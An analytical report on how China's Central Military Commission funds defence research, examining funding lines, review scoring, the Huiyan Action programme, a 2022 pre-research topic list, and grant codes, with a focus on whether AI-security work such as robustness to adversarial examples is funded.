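Western writers often compare the Commission to DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers, who usually stay only a few years, choose ambitious technical goals and pay universities and companies to pursue them. Cheung told a US congressional commission about this comparison in 2023 but did not argue for it.

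There is a reasonable case for comparing the Commission to DARPA. Both are supposed to look beyond the weapons that the armed forces are already buying, and both depend on outside researchers. The Commission reports directly to the CMC, which should give it some protection from officials whose priority is next year's equipment. The spark topics emphasise disruption, in wording much like that of a DARPA announcement. The challenges also resemble the desert races for driverless cars that DARPA held in 2004 and 2005.

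Much of this evidence comes from Clay, who nevertheless rejected the comparison with DARPA. Clay wrote that the Commission lacked DARPA's "vision and research prowess", but didn't explain how to measure either. Kim is more cautious, warning in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC* that the two organisations are not equivalents and that primary sources on the Commission's budget, staff and projects are limited. The lack of sources weakens confident claims for or against the comparison, including Clay's.

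De La Bruyère likened the rapid-response teams to the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the American armed forces buy commercial technology. The comparison seems right, given the teams' short deadlines and interest in existing products. She considered the teams a relatively small program in funding, staff and number of projects.

The Commission also depends on other organs. The Equipment Development Department writes the national weapons strategy and manages procurement, and a separate leading group oversees the most important strategic weapons. Large state-owned companies are still the prime contractors for complex weapons, according to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026), even as universities and national laboratories take on a larger role. The Commission can therefore fund a promising defence against altered images without having the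 power to put it in a drone.

DARPA doesn't buy weapons for the US armed forces either, and many of its successful prototypes were never developed further because no service wanted to pay for the next stage. The Commission's dependence on a procurement organisation is therefore a weak reason to reject the comparison with DARPA. It matters more whether the Commission's staff can start and cancel projects on their own judgement, as DARPA's program managers largely can. Clay's account of the open house day, at which the Commission's leaders gave instructions to their offices, sounds more hierarchical, but one event is not much evidence of how an organisation runs from day to day.

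Spending is harder to compare, because China publishes no budget for the Commission or for defence research and development as a whole. DARPA spends roughly $4 billion a year. Cheung points out that most Chinese research money has gone to development, because China did well by absorbing foreign technology, and that China spent well below advanced industrial economies on basic research. That would have left less for an organisation like the Commission. The balance may be changing. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) describes a system that now pursues original innovation as well as absorbing foreign technology.

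In AI security, the Commission probably differs most from DARPA in how it coordinates research, which is also where the difference matters most. DARPA's GARD program, on defending machine learning against deception, had several teams work on a shared problem and test their defences against one another's attacks. The Commission's technical field fund spreads its money over hundreds of topics, with grants that suit a single research group. These grants could fund a good deal of useful theory about adversarial examples, but combining the results into a defence that the PLA could use would be harder unless another part of the system took on that job.

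## How does the Equipment Development Department pay for pre-research?

The CMC Equipment Development Department funds pre-research mainly by issuing lists of topics and having universities, institutes and companies compete for them. It also leads Huiyan Action (慧眼行动, roughly "discerning eye"), which looks for military uses for results that researchers already have. Research on making AI harder to attack could fit almost anywhere in this system. Outsiders can often find out how to apply, but have much more difficulty learning what the Department chose.

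### Four lines of funding

The Department's 2017 review rules for common technologies and field funds are the best official evidence of how it picks projects, though they date from a five-year plan that ended in 2020. The evidence on the other funding lines is thinner. An undated application form, *装备预研教育部联合基金（重点）申请书*, gives the terms for key projects under a joint fund with the Ministry of Education. *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), from the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, is the most useful source on the defence key laboratories, China's top network of military labs.

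| Line | Purpose | Who can apply | Size and duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common technologies | Engineering research on problems that many weapons share | No limit by type of organisation; secrecy clearance needed for classified topics | Separate spending cap for each topic | Official rules |
| Field funds | Applied basic research | Same as above | Separate cap for each topic | Official rules |
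| Joint fund with the Ministry of Education | Research that meets a stated military need | Probably universities | Key projects: 5 million yuan over three years | Official form, undated |
| Key-laboratory funds | Research in a defence laboratory's specialism | Probably outside researchers as well as the laboratory's own | Unconfirmed | Secondary sources only |

Neither of the first two lines has a standard grant size, because the caps vary by topic. One general field fund topic from August 2018, on simulating systems that combine machinery and software, offered five projects up to 500,000 yuan each, half the maximum for a general grant from the Science and Technology Commission's technical field fund. Common technology projects probably cost more, since the team has to build and test something. For comparison, the first topic in *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a list of open topics for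 a related line, was worth up to 2 million yuan over 24 months.

The same seven experts first score every proposal on a topic without knowing who wrote it. The Department drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. It chooses general field fund projects by this average alone. Applicants for common technologies and key field fund projects must also present their work to a panel, usually of 9 to 13 people. At most half the panel can come from the Department's own expert groups, and the Department draws the others at random from a wider pool.

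The scoring for field funds favours academic merit, even though the department manages weapons procurement. Of the 90 points in the blind review, 30 are for innovation, 25 for feasibility, 20 for the contribution to basic theory and only five for military prospects. A proposal that fitted the topic could lose all five and still easily clear the pass mark of 55. A theorist who studies why classifiers fail could plausibly win a grant without writing much about weapons. For common technologies, military prospects are worth ten points and measurable technical targets another ten.

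At the panel stage, private companies get five extra points. Any applicant also gets one point for each 5% its budget is below the cap, up to four points. Suppose a university averages 82 out of 100 and asks for the full amount, while a private firm averages 78 and asks for 10% less. The firm wins with 85. The bonus fits the wider reforms, which Cheung says required greater market competition, among other things. Rewarding low bids seems less helpful for AI security, where a team may need to spend much of its budget testing a defence against many kinds of attack.

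The joint fund's key projects are ten times the size of that 2018 field fund grant. Applicants must analyse the military need, and their institution's academic committee must review the proposal. Anyone can download the blank application form, but applicants must mark the completed one 秘密 ("secret"), the lowest of China's three levels of classification.

It is unclear how the ministry and the military share the cost. The Department's name isn't on the form, and researchers may leave it out too. A staff page at China University of Mining and Technology lists the Ministry of Education as the sponsor of a joint fund project that ran from December 2023 to December 2025. A reader could easily mistake this for civilian funding, although the page also classes the project as "GF", an abbreviation of 国防 (national defence). The project's two-year length suggests that the fund has smaller grants as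 well as the three-year key ones.

Funds tied to the key laboratories are the hardest to describe. They appear on Chinese researchers' CVs as 装备预研重点实验室基金, and a laboratory typically proposes themes for others to work on. The China Aerospace Studies Institute traces the laboratories to 1991 and considers them the best-funded military labs in China. The 2025 edition of its report profiles 98 laboratories, up from 56 in the previous edition. University laboratories tended to publish the most about their work, followed by those of state-owned companies and then military ones. Any count of AI security projects based on public sources will therefore probably lean towards universities, even if the more sensitive work happens elsewhere.

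### What the procurement website shows

Much of the Department's contact with outsiders goes through the PLA's weapons procurement website, 全军武器装备采购信息网. The General Armament Department launched it on 4 January 2015, partly to break down barriers that kept companies out of military procurement, according to Defense Mirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (2015). IBTimes India's *China launches weapons procurement website* reported that the site had about 350 items at first, including composite materials and 4G base stations on wheels. Shine's *China launches website on military weaponry procurement* reported that companies, military buyers and individual staff could register for consultation and further information. What people can read without an account may have changed since then.

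A 2017 call from the navy is the clearest example of how the website separates open and classified topics. The navy invited proposals on 69 pre-research topics (海军, 2017). Anyone could read 31 of them online, but applicants had to visit a query point in Beijing, Chongqing, Shanghai, Shenyang, Xi'an or Shenzhen to see the other 38. The navy excluded foreign-controlled companies and any organisation whose legal representative was not a Chinese citizen.

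The open topics were detailed. One required software that could distinguish warships from civilian vessels with at least 95% accuracy on images from real naval equipment, and it listed a contact's name and telephone number. About 45% of the navy's topics were open, compared with probably fewer than 5% in the Commission's technical field fund. But the navy ran this call itself, so the 45% figure doesn't show how much the Department publishes.

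Under the 2017 rules, the Department accepted applications for common technologies and field funds only in person, even for unclassified topics. Some military bodies disclose less about the work they fund. In 2022 an unnamed PLA unit (中国人民解放军某部) ran a competition to develop test instruments, and applicants had to collect the full description of the work at a meeting. They also needed secrecy clearance and approval as equipment suppliers before they could apply.

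After each review, the Department was supposed to post the names of the shortlisted organisations for seven days, through the same channel it had used to announce the topic. Someone who checked the website every week in 2017 could perhaps have compiled a useful list of teams working on open topics. The names for classified topics would presumably have been available only at the query points.

The Department has also used the website to pass technology to civilian companies. Go Taikonauts (2018) reported that the Department released 4,038 declassified defence patents there in April 2018, on subjects such as radar, satellite navigation and new materials. Later that year, the Department planned to show products from private companies and universities in the site's online exhibition hall, according to a notice for a military-civil fusion exhibition it co-organised.

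The PLA has another procurement website with a similar name, 军队采购网. The National University of Defense Technology used it for an electronic tender in January 2025. The university didn't accept paper bids, but bidders still had to bring three discs, one encrypted and two unencrypted, and show identity cards at the bid opening. A tender on this site isn't necessarily for research, let alone pre-research.

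### Huiyan Action: an open call for closed proposals

Huiyan Action doesn't set topics. The Nanchang guide had an entry for it in 2022, but the fullest account of how it works is the 2023 call from the Department (军委装备发展部), *2023 年度“慧眼行动”创新成果征集公告*. The Department invited civilian universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, private firms, local state-owned companies and several kinds of laboratory to submit work that could move quickly into military equipment.

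A result had to be innovative, have an important military use, and come with evidence that the underlying principle worked. It could not have received earlier support from the equipment system or, on the most natural reading, have entered a competition for equipment projects. These exclusions covered the result rather than the applicant, so a university with other equipment grants could presumably still apply. The Department seems to have wanted work that its usual lists of topics had missed.

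Suppose a team at a civilian university has built software that finds poisoned images in training data. It would apply using *“慧眼行动”创新成果转化应用项目申报书* (2023), a form that Zhejiang University of Technology posted in June 2023. The team would first choose between two categories, "frontier scanning" (前沿扫描类) and "rapid application" (快速应用类). The form doesn't define either, but finished software would probably fit the second. The instructions allow the team to describe only what it has already achieved, including whether it has tested the software in simulation or in the field.

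The team would also explain how the military might use the software and what further work that would take. It would set yearly goals and propose a budget. Neither the call nor the form gives a maximum grant or a standard project length. The budget has a line for profit, as does the joint fund's, so both kinds of funding look more like contracts than ordinary academic grants. The team would also list its patents, software copyrights and trade secrets, who had paid for them, and any licences it had granted.

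Applicants also report earlier military support on the form. The program is for results without equipment funding, so the Department may use the answers to check that applicants qualify. The military also pays for things other than equipment, so some applicants may have received military support and still qualify.

Applicants leave one part of the form blank. Later, during what the form calls user selection, a "user department" has the organisation that would lead the military application fill it in. So our team would apply without knowing who might use its software. If the process worked as designed, someone in the military would then have to want the software enough to bring in an organisation that could put it to use. That is a better sign of demand than a high score from reviewers, though outsiders would rarely see it.

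A program supplied for Huiyan applicants would turn the team's answers on the form into a data package and generate a project ID. The team then had to burn the package to a disc and submit it to one of the procurement website's branch centres through channels for classified material. The deadline was 6 p.m. on 30 June 2023, and applicants couldn't change a proposal after submitting it. The team could then check its progress by entering the ID on the website's Huiyan page.

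This arrangement keeps the proposals off the internet. Only the ID and a status message need to be online, so someone who broke into the public website should learn little about what applicants proposed. The Department asked all applicants to send discs through classified channels, even though the form lets them mark their result "public" instead of "secret".

Treating unclassified results this way is reasonable. Our team may already have published its method for finding poisoned images, so a foreign reader would learn nothing new from that part of the proposal, but a plan to use the method on a particular military image collection would reveal more. Several hundred such proposals together would also be a good guide to promising Chinese technology. The Department may also be acting partly out of habit, since it already required in-person submission for its other lines.

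The procedure fits poorly with Huiyan's aim of supporting work from outside the equipment system. A small AI company with no military customers is unlikely to have a classified courier or a secure room. The branch centres may help such companies, but the call doesn't include details of how. A university that already does defence research would find the procedure much easier, so the program could end up favouring familiar institutions again.

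The call's lack of topics is at least as much of a problem as the secrecy for anyone trying to measure AI security research. The call doesn't name any technologies, so it can't show whether Huiyan has ever paid for AI security work, such as research on adversarial examples or data poisoning.

### Calls since 2023

The latest Huiyan call that is easy to find is from 2023. The Department may have stopped the program, moved later calls to restricted channels, or kept posting them on the procurement website while fewer universities copied them. None of these explanations is clearly the best, so the lack of visible calls from 2024 to 2026 is weak evidence that Huiyan ended.

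The wider system was still active in those years. The joint fund project at China University of Mining and Technology was due to run until the end of 2025. The 2025 regulations on military equipment research have 49 articles in eight chapters, according to Naval Technology. They include rules on managing costs and accepting finished work, so they may have changed some of the 2017 procedures. The defence ministry described the regulations only in outline.

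Some recent calls that mention the Department are for programs it doesn't fund. In April 2025, for example, a notice about a civilian program for new materials, *关于组织申报重点新材料研发及应用国家科技重大专项（科技创新 2030 重大项目）2025 年度项目（公开竞争类）的通知* (2025), went to the Department's general office and to the Commission, along with provincial governments and civilian ministries. Each lead applicant had to apply through a single recommending body. The addressees were probably those bodies. If so, the Department could recommend applicants for the program.

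## What do the published calls ask for?

The published calls include plenty of conventional computer security and some work on robots that can cope with jamming, but almost nothing on making AI models harder to fool. The most detailed call is a 2022 list of 66 research topics, most of them about chips, components and instruments. The best source on purchases is CSET's review of more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Neither source covers classified work.

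### Who issued the 2022 list?

Zhejiang Gongshang University, a civilian university in Hangzhou, posted the 2022 list of open topics on its website. The title places the topics under "equipment pre-research for shared information systems", but the 47-page document does not identify its issuer.

The list probably came from the CMC Equipment Development Department. The Department's 2017 review rules describe numbered topics, each with a classification, a spending cap and a planned number of winners, and the list has a column for each of these. The rules also set a range of readiness levels for common technologies, 4 to 6, and all but one of the list's 66 topics fall within it. The exception is a level 3 project on storing military data in DNA. The list's title also uses the same word for "shared", 共用, that the Department uses for its common technologies (共用技术).

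This evidence is good but circumstantial. The rules covered a plan that ended in 2020, and another military body could have copied the Department's format, since the navy has run its own pre-research call. But the 2022 topics include helmets for soldiers, brakes for aircraft and an imaging sonar, which suggests a funder that works for all the services. SASTIND also funds pre-research, though it seems a less likely source for topics about infantry equipment and command posts.

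The title also describes the projects as 基础类, which can mean "basic" or "foundational". "Foundational" is the better translation, because most of the topics are about parts that many kinds of equipment need. The projects are also not basic research in the usual sense, since 49 of the 66 are at level 5, where a technology should work in fairly realistic conditions.

### One topic in detail

Topic 31511080101 is a good example of how much the list reveals. It is about a computing architecture with built-in security.

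| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 内生安全计算架构设计与验证技术 | Designing and verifying a computing architecture with built-in security |
| Classification | 公开 | Open |
| Spending cap | 400 | 4 million yuan, because the list counts in units of 10,000 |
| Number supported | 1 | One winning organisation |
| Duration | 36 | Three years |
| Readiness | 4 | The technology should work in a laboratory by the end |
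| Results | 原型系统、研究报告、发明专利、论文等 | A prototype, reports, patents and papers |

The median cap on the list is also 4 million yuan. The largest is 20 million yuan, for a fast multi-core processor, and the caps total about 300 million yuan.

The longest field, which describes the research, starts from the premise that nobody can remove every vulnerability from an information system, so the hardware and system software should stop attackers from exploiting the ones that remain. For example, suppose a program sets aside space for a 20-character name and an attacker sends 200 characters. The extra text can overwrite the memory that determines which instruction the processor runs next, which may let the attacker take control. Programmers would normally patch the program, but the winning team would design a processor and operating system that detect and block the abnormal step even while the faulty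 program is running.

The field then sets targets for the design, which had to resist seven classes of flaw, including buffer errors like this one, code injection and information leaks. It also had to run existing applications without changes to their code. The team couldn't rely on heterogeneous redundancy, in which several differently built systems do the same job and compare their answers. To test the design, the team had to run flawed applications on a reprogrammable chip that imitated the new processor. The tests had to cover at least three types of application and seven kinds of flaw.

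This work could protect a computer that runs AI, although the entry doesn't mention AI. For example, an attacker would find it harder to break into a drone's computer and replace its target-recognition model. But the architecture wouldn't stop a pattern painted on a truck from making the model mistake the truck for a bus, because the image is legitimate input and the processor would carry out every instruction as intended.

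### Security without robust models

Five other topics on the 2022 list are mainly about security:

- Finding security flaws in processors (5.1 million yuan). The tool had to detect at least 85% of publicly known flaws and find at least ten undisclosed ones in open-source or Chinese processors.
- Confirming known flaws in operating systems, databases and office software (5 million yuan), with data from at least 50 sources.
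- Protecting military system software from tampering (6.5 million yuan), on at least two Chinese processors and two Chinese operating systems.
- Securing the encryption in reprogrammable chips (6 million yuan), partly by using machine learning to look for leaks in measurements such as power consumption.
- Letting organisations analyse their combined data without showing it to each other (2.8 million yuan).

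The first of these could help attackers as well as defenders. Its stated purpose is to make Chinese processors more secure, but foreign products may also use open-source processor designs, so an undisclosed flaw in a shared design could let attackers into those products.

The data-sharing topic, 31511130302, comes closest to AI security because it includes training models jointly on encrypted data. The method is called secure multi-party computation. Suppose three commands want to know how many of their vehicles need repairs in total, but none wants to reveal its own figure. Each command splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it:

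a = a₁ + a₂ + a₃, b = b₁ + b₂ + b₃, c = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

Each command keeps one share of its own number and sends one to each of the others. The first then announces a₁ + b₁ + c₁, the second a₂ + b₂ + c₂, and the third a₃ + b₃ + c₃. The three announced figures add up to a + b + c, but no command has seen another's number. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that single shares reveal nothing.)

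Multiplication is harder because the parties have to exchange more messages, which is probably why the list includes a speed target of more than 10 million multiplication operations per second. The winning system also had to let two parties train an XGBoost model together in under 1,000 seconds, with each party supplying 50,000 rows and 500 columns of data. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and works well on tables, such as maintenance records.

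Keeping training data secret counts as AI security, but it doesn't make the trained model robust. One command could enter false records, by mistake or because someone had broken into its database, and the other commands would see only shares of those records. Secure computation can therefore make poisoned data harder to spot unless the system includes separate checks, which the topic doesn't require.

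Around a dozen topics use AI or provide hardware for it, but none has a target for performance against deliberate deception. One system had to find objects in a drone's video and send short descriptions when jamming left too little bandwidth for pictures. It needed at least 85% detection accuracy and a delay of no more than 100 milliseconds. Software for finding defects in electronic components needed at least 99% accuracy. A team could meet these targets without testing its model on an altered image.

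### Why is AI robustness missing?

None of the 66 topics is about adversarial examples, poisoned models or the robustness of AI models in general. The military might classify such topics, fund them through other programs, or spend little on them.

Secrecy is plausible because the list covers only open topics and is plainly incomplete. It omits project 31511060401, even though the winners of topics 1 to 7 had to help that project's lead organisation with integration tests. The project presumably combines the seven topics' products, such as an eye-controlled interface, a night-vision helmet and 3D maps, into one system for soldiers and commanders.

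Gaps in the numbering suggest that other projects are missing from the list. For example, the list includes 31511080305 and 31511080306 but not 31511080301 to 31511080304. It has 14 topics whose numbers begin with 31511. If the issuer numbered topics consecutively within each subgroup, at least 11 more with that prefix are missing, including 31511060401. Whole subgroups may be missing as well.

The missing projects aren't necessarily classified. The issuer could have awarded some in an earlier year or put them on a separate list for projects that weren't "foundational". If open topics still required no secrecy clearance, as under the 2017 rules, a company without clearance could have won the eye-tracking topic. It would then have had to take part in tests for project 31511060401, which would be a problem if that project were secret.

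The issuer also seems willing to publish some weaknesses. In the topic on protecting system software, it states that Chinese operating systems lack sound protection against tampering, and that some of their secure start-up mechanisms even depend on Microsoft's technology. China doesn't treat attacks on AI models as too sensitive to discuss either, since the civilian National Key R&D Program sought defences against model tampering and theft in a 2022 draft guide on cyberspace security. But the military might classify a topic that specified which sensors to protect and what accuracy they needed under attack.

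The best explanation for the lack of a dedicated topic is probably that the military funds this work through other programs. Of the 66 topics, 52 are in groups for components, chips and measuring instruments, so even a military that spent heavily on AI robustness would have put little of that work here. The required readiness levels may also be too high. In 2022, researchers were still breaking many proposed defences against adversarial examples, so a reviewer could reasonably have put much of that work at level 3 or below. Work at those levels would suit the Department's field funds or the technical field fund of the CMC Science and Technology Commission.

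But secrecy and other programs don't explain why the published AI topics set no targets for resisting deception. The issuer could have required the drone software to keep its 85% accuracy on video with decoys, and this wouldn't have needed a separate program. Perhaps it planned to add such tests to the contract, or wanted a working system before worrying about attackers. Or the people writing the requirements may not have considered deception very important. The lack of targets is modest evidence that resisting deception was a low priority, though it comes from one year and one list.

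### What did PLA units ask companies for?

Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues reviewed in *China's Military AI Wish List* were for products or prototypes. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, compared with two or three years for the pre-research topics. The review found no requests for major weapons systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* doesn't break the requests down by issuer, so they are evidence about the PLA as a whole and not about the two CMC organs.

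The total of more than 9,000 covers documents that might involve AI, which the study identified using keywords and a language model. Its definition included data collection and hardware that could support AI. The researchers then examined a large subset by hand. They didn't count requests by technique or task, because some were vague and others covered several tasks at once, so the study can't be used to calculate what share of the PLA's AI requests concerned security.

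#### Protecting AI

The paper describes no request to protect AI models in general from poisoned data, theft or adversarial examples. The closest requests are for face recognition for military bases. One asked for "anti-spoofing features", and another for "liveness" detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera and not, say, a photograph. These features defend against someone who deliberately tries to fool a recognition system, so they count as AI security in a narrow sense.

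Companies already sell face recognition with these features, so a base commander could ask for them. But no standard product protects a military ship classifier against every kind of altered image. Robustness may therefore reach the PLA first in products where civilian customers, such as banks, have already demanded it. That is a guess, but it fits the short deadlines better than the idea that PLA units were funding new defences.

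Other requests are easy to mistake for AI security. The PLA wanted AI tools to detect "cyber backdoors", but these tools are listed under network maintenance, so the term presumably means hidden ways into a computer system. A backdoor in a model is a learned error, like the one triggered by the yellow mark on a tank, and a scanner that finds one kind of backdoor won't necessarily find the other.

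The PLA also asked for a platform to hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems and trace attacks to their source. Better network security would make it harder to steal or alter a model stored on a military server. But like the secure processor, it would not protect a model from misleading images that arrive through a camera.

#### Countering AI

One request called for four models and three benchmark datasets for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Deepfake detection protects people from other people's AI rather than protecting the PLA's own models, though a good detector would have to resist forgers who adapt their fakes to get past it.

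PLA bodies also asked for tools to make deepfakes, including a library of samples for replacing faces in videos. They requested ways to jam satellite communications and a simulator of social engineering, the practice of tricking people into revealing sensitive information. Probasco and colleagues don't describe a request for software to fool an opponent's AI models. PLA writers discuss such attacks openly, so this gap probably doesn't reflect a lack of military interest. Specific attacks may be too secret for a public notice.

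Two requests came closer to the problem of recognising targets despite deception. One was for better ways to recognise camouflaged people, and the other was for help distinguishing missile targets from background clutter. Camouflage is deliberate, but it is ordinarily designed to fool human eyes. A model that can detect people despite it could still fail against a pattern designed to mislead that particular model.

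#### Autonomy

The study is least informative about autonomy because it largely leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. It includes one request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for algorithms to counter jamming, and for communications within drone swarms and satellite constellations. These could make autonomous machines more reliable, but mostly by keeping them connected, and a drone that has lost its connection still needs to decide sensibly what to do next.

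The study doesn't cite the individual requests, because the documents are no longer online and are sensitive, so readers can't check whether a request for image recognition also required tests with decoys. The study is better evidence of what PLA units wanted to buy than of what they required in testing.

### Swarms that cope with interference

A 2025 guide from the 群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室, a national-level key laboratory for swarm coordination and autonomy, gives a better view of research on reliable autonomy. In it, the laboratory invites outside researchers to apply for grants on nine topics. Grants are capped at 200,000 yuan for seven of the topics and 250,000 yuan for the other two. If the laboratory awarded one grant per topic, the round would cost at most 1.9 million yuan, less than half the cap for the secure computing architecture.

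The guide doesn't name the body that oversees the laboratory. Several topics are explicitly about electronic warfare or military confrontation, so the work clearly has a military purpose. But the laboratory could belong to the defence industry and get its money from SASTIND or a state-owned company, so there isn't enough evidence to count these grants as CMC funding.

The sixth topic is the most relevant and involves multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several machines learn by trial and error to work towards a shared goal. For example, five ground robots might learn to search a building while telling each other which rooms they have checked. If they always had a perfect connection during training, they may search the same rooms repeatedly once an enemy jams their radios. Researchers could instead train them with messages that arrive late, get cut short or disappear, so that they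 learn to act on less information.

The winning team must study how interference affects the robots' learned behaviour and develop ways to adapt to changes in bandwidth and in the links between robots. The topic is therefore about keeping robots that rely on a learned model reliable under deliberate attack, but the attacker interferes with the messages between robots, and the topic doesn't mention altering what their cameras see. The team must deliver a simulator, algorithms with source code, at least three reports and at least one paper.

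Another topic is data sharing between unmanned ground vehicles when an enemy might steal or change the data. The guide suggests a blockchain, encryption that permits calculations on encrypted data, and identity checks on each vehicle that joins the network. Such a system could reject a map that someone had altered in transit. It would be less useful if a vehicle misidentified a decoy as a tank from its camera images, because the false report would still have a valid signature. The guide also asks for software that detects abnormal behaviour by comparing several vehicles, which might catch the error if the others had a better view.

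The remaining topics show how broad reliable autonomy can be. Two are about vehicle navigation with little guidance or without satellites, including on snow-covered ground. A third is about recognising drivable terrain by day and night. This research would make vehicles more dependable in war, but they would have to deal with snow and darkness in peacetime too. The guide also includes an airless tyre, which would help a robot keep moving but has nothing to do with AI security.

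### The civilian agency's guide

SASTIND published a comparable guide to defence research, *基础研究与前沿技术项目指南* (2018). It listed 17 key tasks, with grants of 3–5 million yuan, and 24 smaller research directions, with grants of 1–3 million yuan. The grants would normally last two or three years. Universities could also apply for 500,000 to 1 million yuan to support approved defence specialisms.

One of the six themes was intelligent detection, recognition and autonomous control. Its topics included adaptive flight control for rockets, decision-making in simulated battles, and recognising and tracking targets in complicated scenes. The theme on information security and communications had two key tasks about security. One was to use "intelligent" methods to find vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices. The other was to use data analysis to decide which electronic documents should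 be classified or declassified.

Both tasks use AI to protect information rather than protecting AI itself. The 2022 list similarly focuses more on ordinary hardware and software flaws than on the weaknesses of learned models. This emphasis was less surprising in 2018 because military use of modern machine learning was at an earlier stage.

SASTIND's guide also reveals less than the 2022 list because it gives only a title for each task. Private companies had to ask the relevant authorities for the technical targets. A task called "target recognition in complex scenes" could have included tests with decoys, but the title wouldn't show it. SASTIND also told applicants to coordinate with civilian and military research programs and avoid applying for the same work through more than one channel, so a subject could be missing from its guide because another funder was already covering it.

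### Searching by keyword

Neither 对抗样本 (adversarial examples) nor 智能安全, a looser term for the security of intelligent systems, appears in the 2022 list, the laboratory guide or SASTIND's guide. Shorter terms do appear, but usually with another meaning. For example, four of the laboratory's nine topics include 对抗, always in its military sense.

The term 鲁棒 ("robust") is no more reliable. In the 2022 list, it describes earphones that work in noise of up to 120 decibels and a circuit that keeps a voltage steady. In the laboratory's guide, it mostly refers to navigation. 可信 ("trusted" or "trustworthy") describes a cryptographic module in the 2022 list and a general requirement for military information systems in SASTIND's guide.

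A keyword search can also miss relevant work. The laboratory's topic on robots that learn to cope with jamming is closer to AI security than anything a search for 鲁棒 or 可信 finds in these three documents, but it contains neither word. It uses 抗干扰, "resistance to interference", which is also common in research on radios and radar. Counting AI security topics would require reading the full entries, which SASTIND didn't publish.

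## What do grant acknowledgements in research papers show?

Grant acknowledgements are good evidence that the CMC Science and Technology Commission funds some openly published research, but the clearest examples are studies of the human brain. Eighteen searches (ten of the preprint archive arXiv, four of the medical database PubMed and four of the wider web, one of them in Chinese) found two papers with the code of the basic strengthening program, neither of them about AI security. They also found seven Chinese-funded papers on adversarial examples, whose authors name no CMC program. The search tool matched meanings rather than exact text, which works poorly for finding a code, so it could easily have missed relevant papers.

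Most researchers thank their funders in a short note at the end of a paper or, in many Chinese journals, on the first page. Funders like to be acknowledged because they count papers as results. The winner of the 2022 topic on secure computing architecture, for example, had to deliver papers along with a prototype. The note usually includes the name of a program and a grant code. To show from a note that the CMC funds AI security, a reader has to connect the code to a program, the program to an organ of the CMC, and the grant to the work in the paper. The last connection is the hardest because researchers rarely state in the note what each grant paid for.

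### Reading the codes

American military award numbers are a useful comparison because they follow a public system. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples with little extra computation, acknowledges DARPA and the research offices of the US Navy, Army and Air Force. One of its Navy grants is N00014-24-1-2547. The first six characters identify the Office of Naval Research, 24 is the fiscal year, 1 means that the award is a grant, and 2547 is a serial number. Anyone can look up such an award in a federal spending database. The acknowledgement is still incomplete, because it gives no number for the DARPA award.

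Chinese military codes seem to have similar components, but no comparable public register exists to check them against. The table gives their most likely meanings.

| Code or pattern | Probable meaning | Funder | CMC money? | Basis for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-JCJQ-ZD-263-04 | Basic strengthening program, key project | Science and Technology Commission | Yes | The paper's authors name the funder and program |
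| 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252 | Basic strengthening program, fund | Science and Technology Commission | Very probably | Same format as the code above |
| JCKY2019110B009 | Defence basic scientific research | SASTIND | No | Usual reading of the prefix |
| "163" | Innovation special zone | Science and Technology Commission | Yes, if the reading is right | Program's nickname; no paper found |
| 11 digits starting with 31511 | Equipment pre-research topic | Probably the Equipment Development Department | Probably | The 2022 list of topics; no paper found |
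| 18JCJQJC46100 | Award for distinguished young scholars | Tianjin Natural Science Foundation | No | The paper's authors name the funder |

JCJQ matches the first letters of the syllables in 基础加强 (*jīchǔ jiāqiáng*), or "basic strengthening". The best confirmation is in *Effects of audiovisual interactions on working memory*, which credits a "Military Science and Technology Commission Basic Strengthening Plan Project" and gives the first code in the table. This links the code to both the program and the Commission, at least for this grant.

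The meaning of the middle letters is less certain. ZD may stand for 重点 (*zhòngdiǎn*, "key") and JJ for 基金 (*jījīn*, "fund"), as the program has both key basic research projects and a technical field fund. The 04 at the end of the first code may mean that the grant was the fourth part of a larger project, possibly shared by several institutions. These readings are guesses based on spelling and format.

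The serial numbers could eventually help to estimate how many grants the program makes. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building. If the Commission numbers its fund grants from 1 each year, the code 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252 means that it made at least 252 in 2020. That would be plausible for a fund that offered 403 topics in the round described in the Nanchang guide. If someone collected k codes at random from one year and the highest serial number was m, the standard estimate of the total would be

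m + m/k − 1.

With one code, numbered 252, this gives an estimate of 503, but the margin of error is very large because that code could easily come from a series of 300 or 1,500 codes. With 30 codes, the estimate would be only about 3% above the highest number found.

A search for the letters JCJQ alone will produce false matches. *Graph Empirical Mode Decomposition-Based Data Augmentation Applied to Gifted Children MRI Analysis* acknowledges grant 18JCJQJC46100, which is from a Tianjin city fund for distinguished young scholars. In that number, JQ probably stands for 杰青 (*jiéqīng*), short for "distinguished young". Hyphens help to distinguish the military grant numbers, since both military examples have a four-digit year, a hyphen, JCJQ, another hyphen and then two more letters.

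The letters JCKY match the initials of 基础科研 (*jīchǔ kēyán*), "basic scientific research", and people usually associate the code with SASTIND's program of that name. JCKY is easy to confuse with JCJQ because both start with the word for "basic" and both indicate defence funding. But SASTIND isn't part of the CMC, so a count of CMC grants should leave JCKY out.

The number 163 is nearly useless as a search term because it can occur by chance in any long grant number. It also appears in the contact details of many Chinese authors, since 163.com is one of China's most popular email services. The program's full name, 国防科技创新特区, would work better for papers that include it.

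Equipment pre-research codes would be the most informative if they matched the topic numbers in the calls. For example, if a paper on processor design acknowledged grant 31511080101, a reader could look up that number in the 2022 list and find the topic, a secure computing architecture, along with its budget and targets. No paper with a matching code has turned up, and the funder may give winning projects a different number from the topic they applied under.

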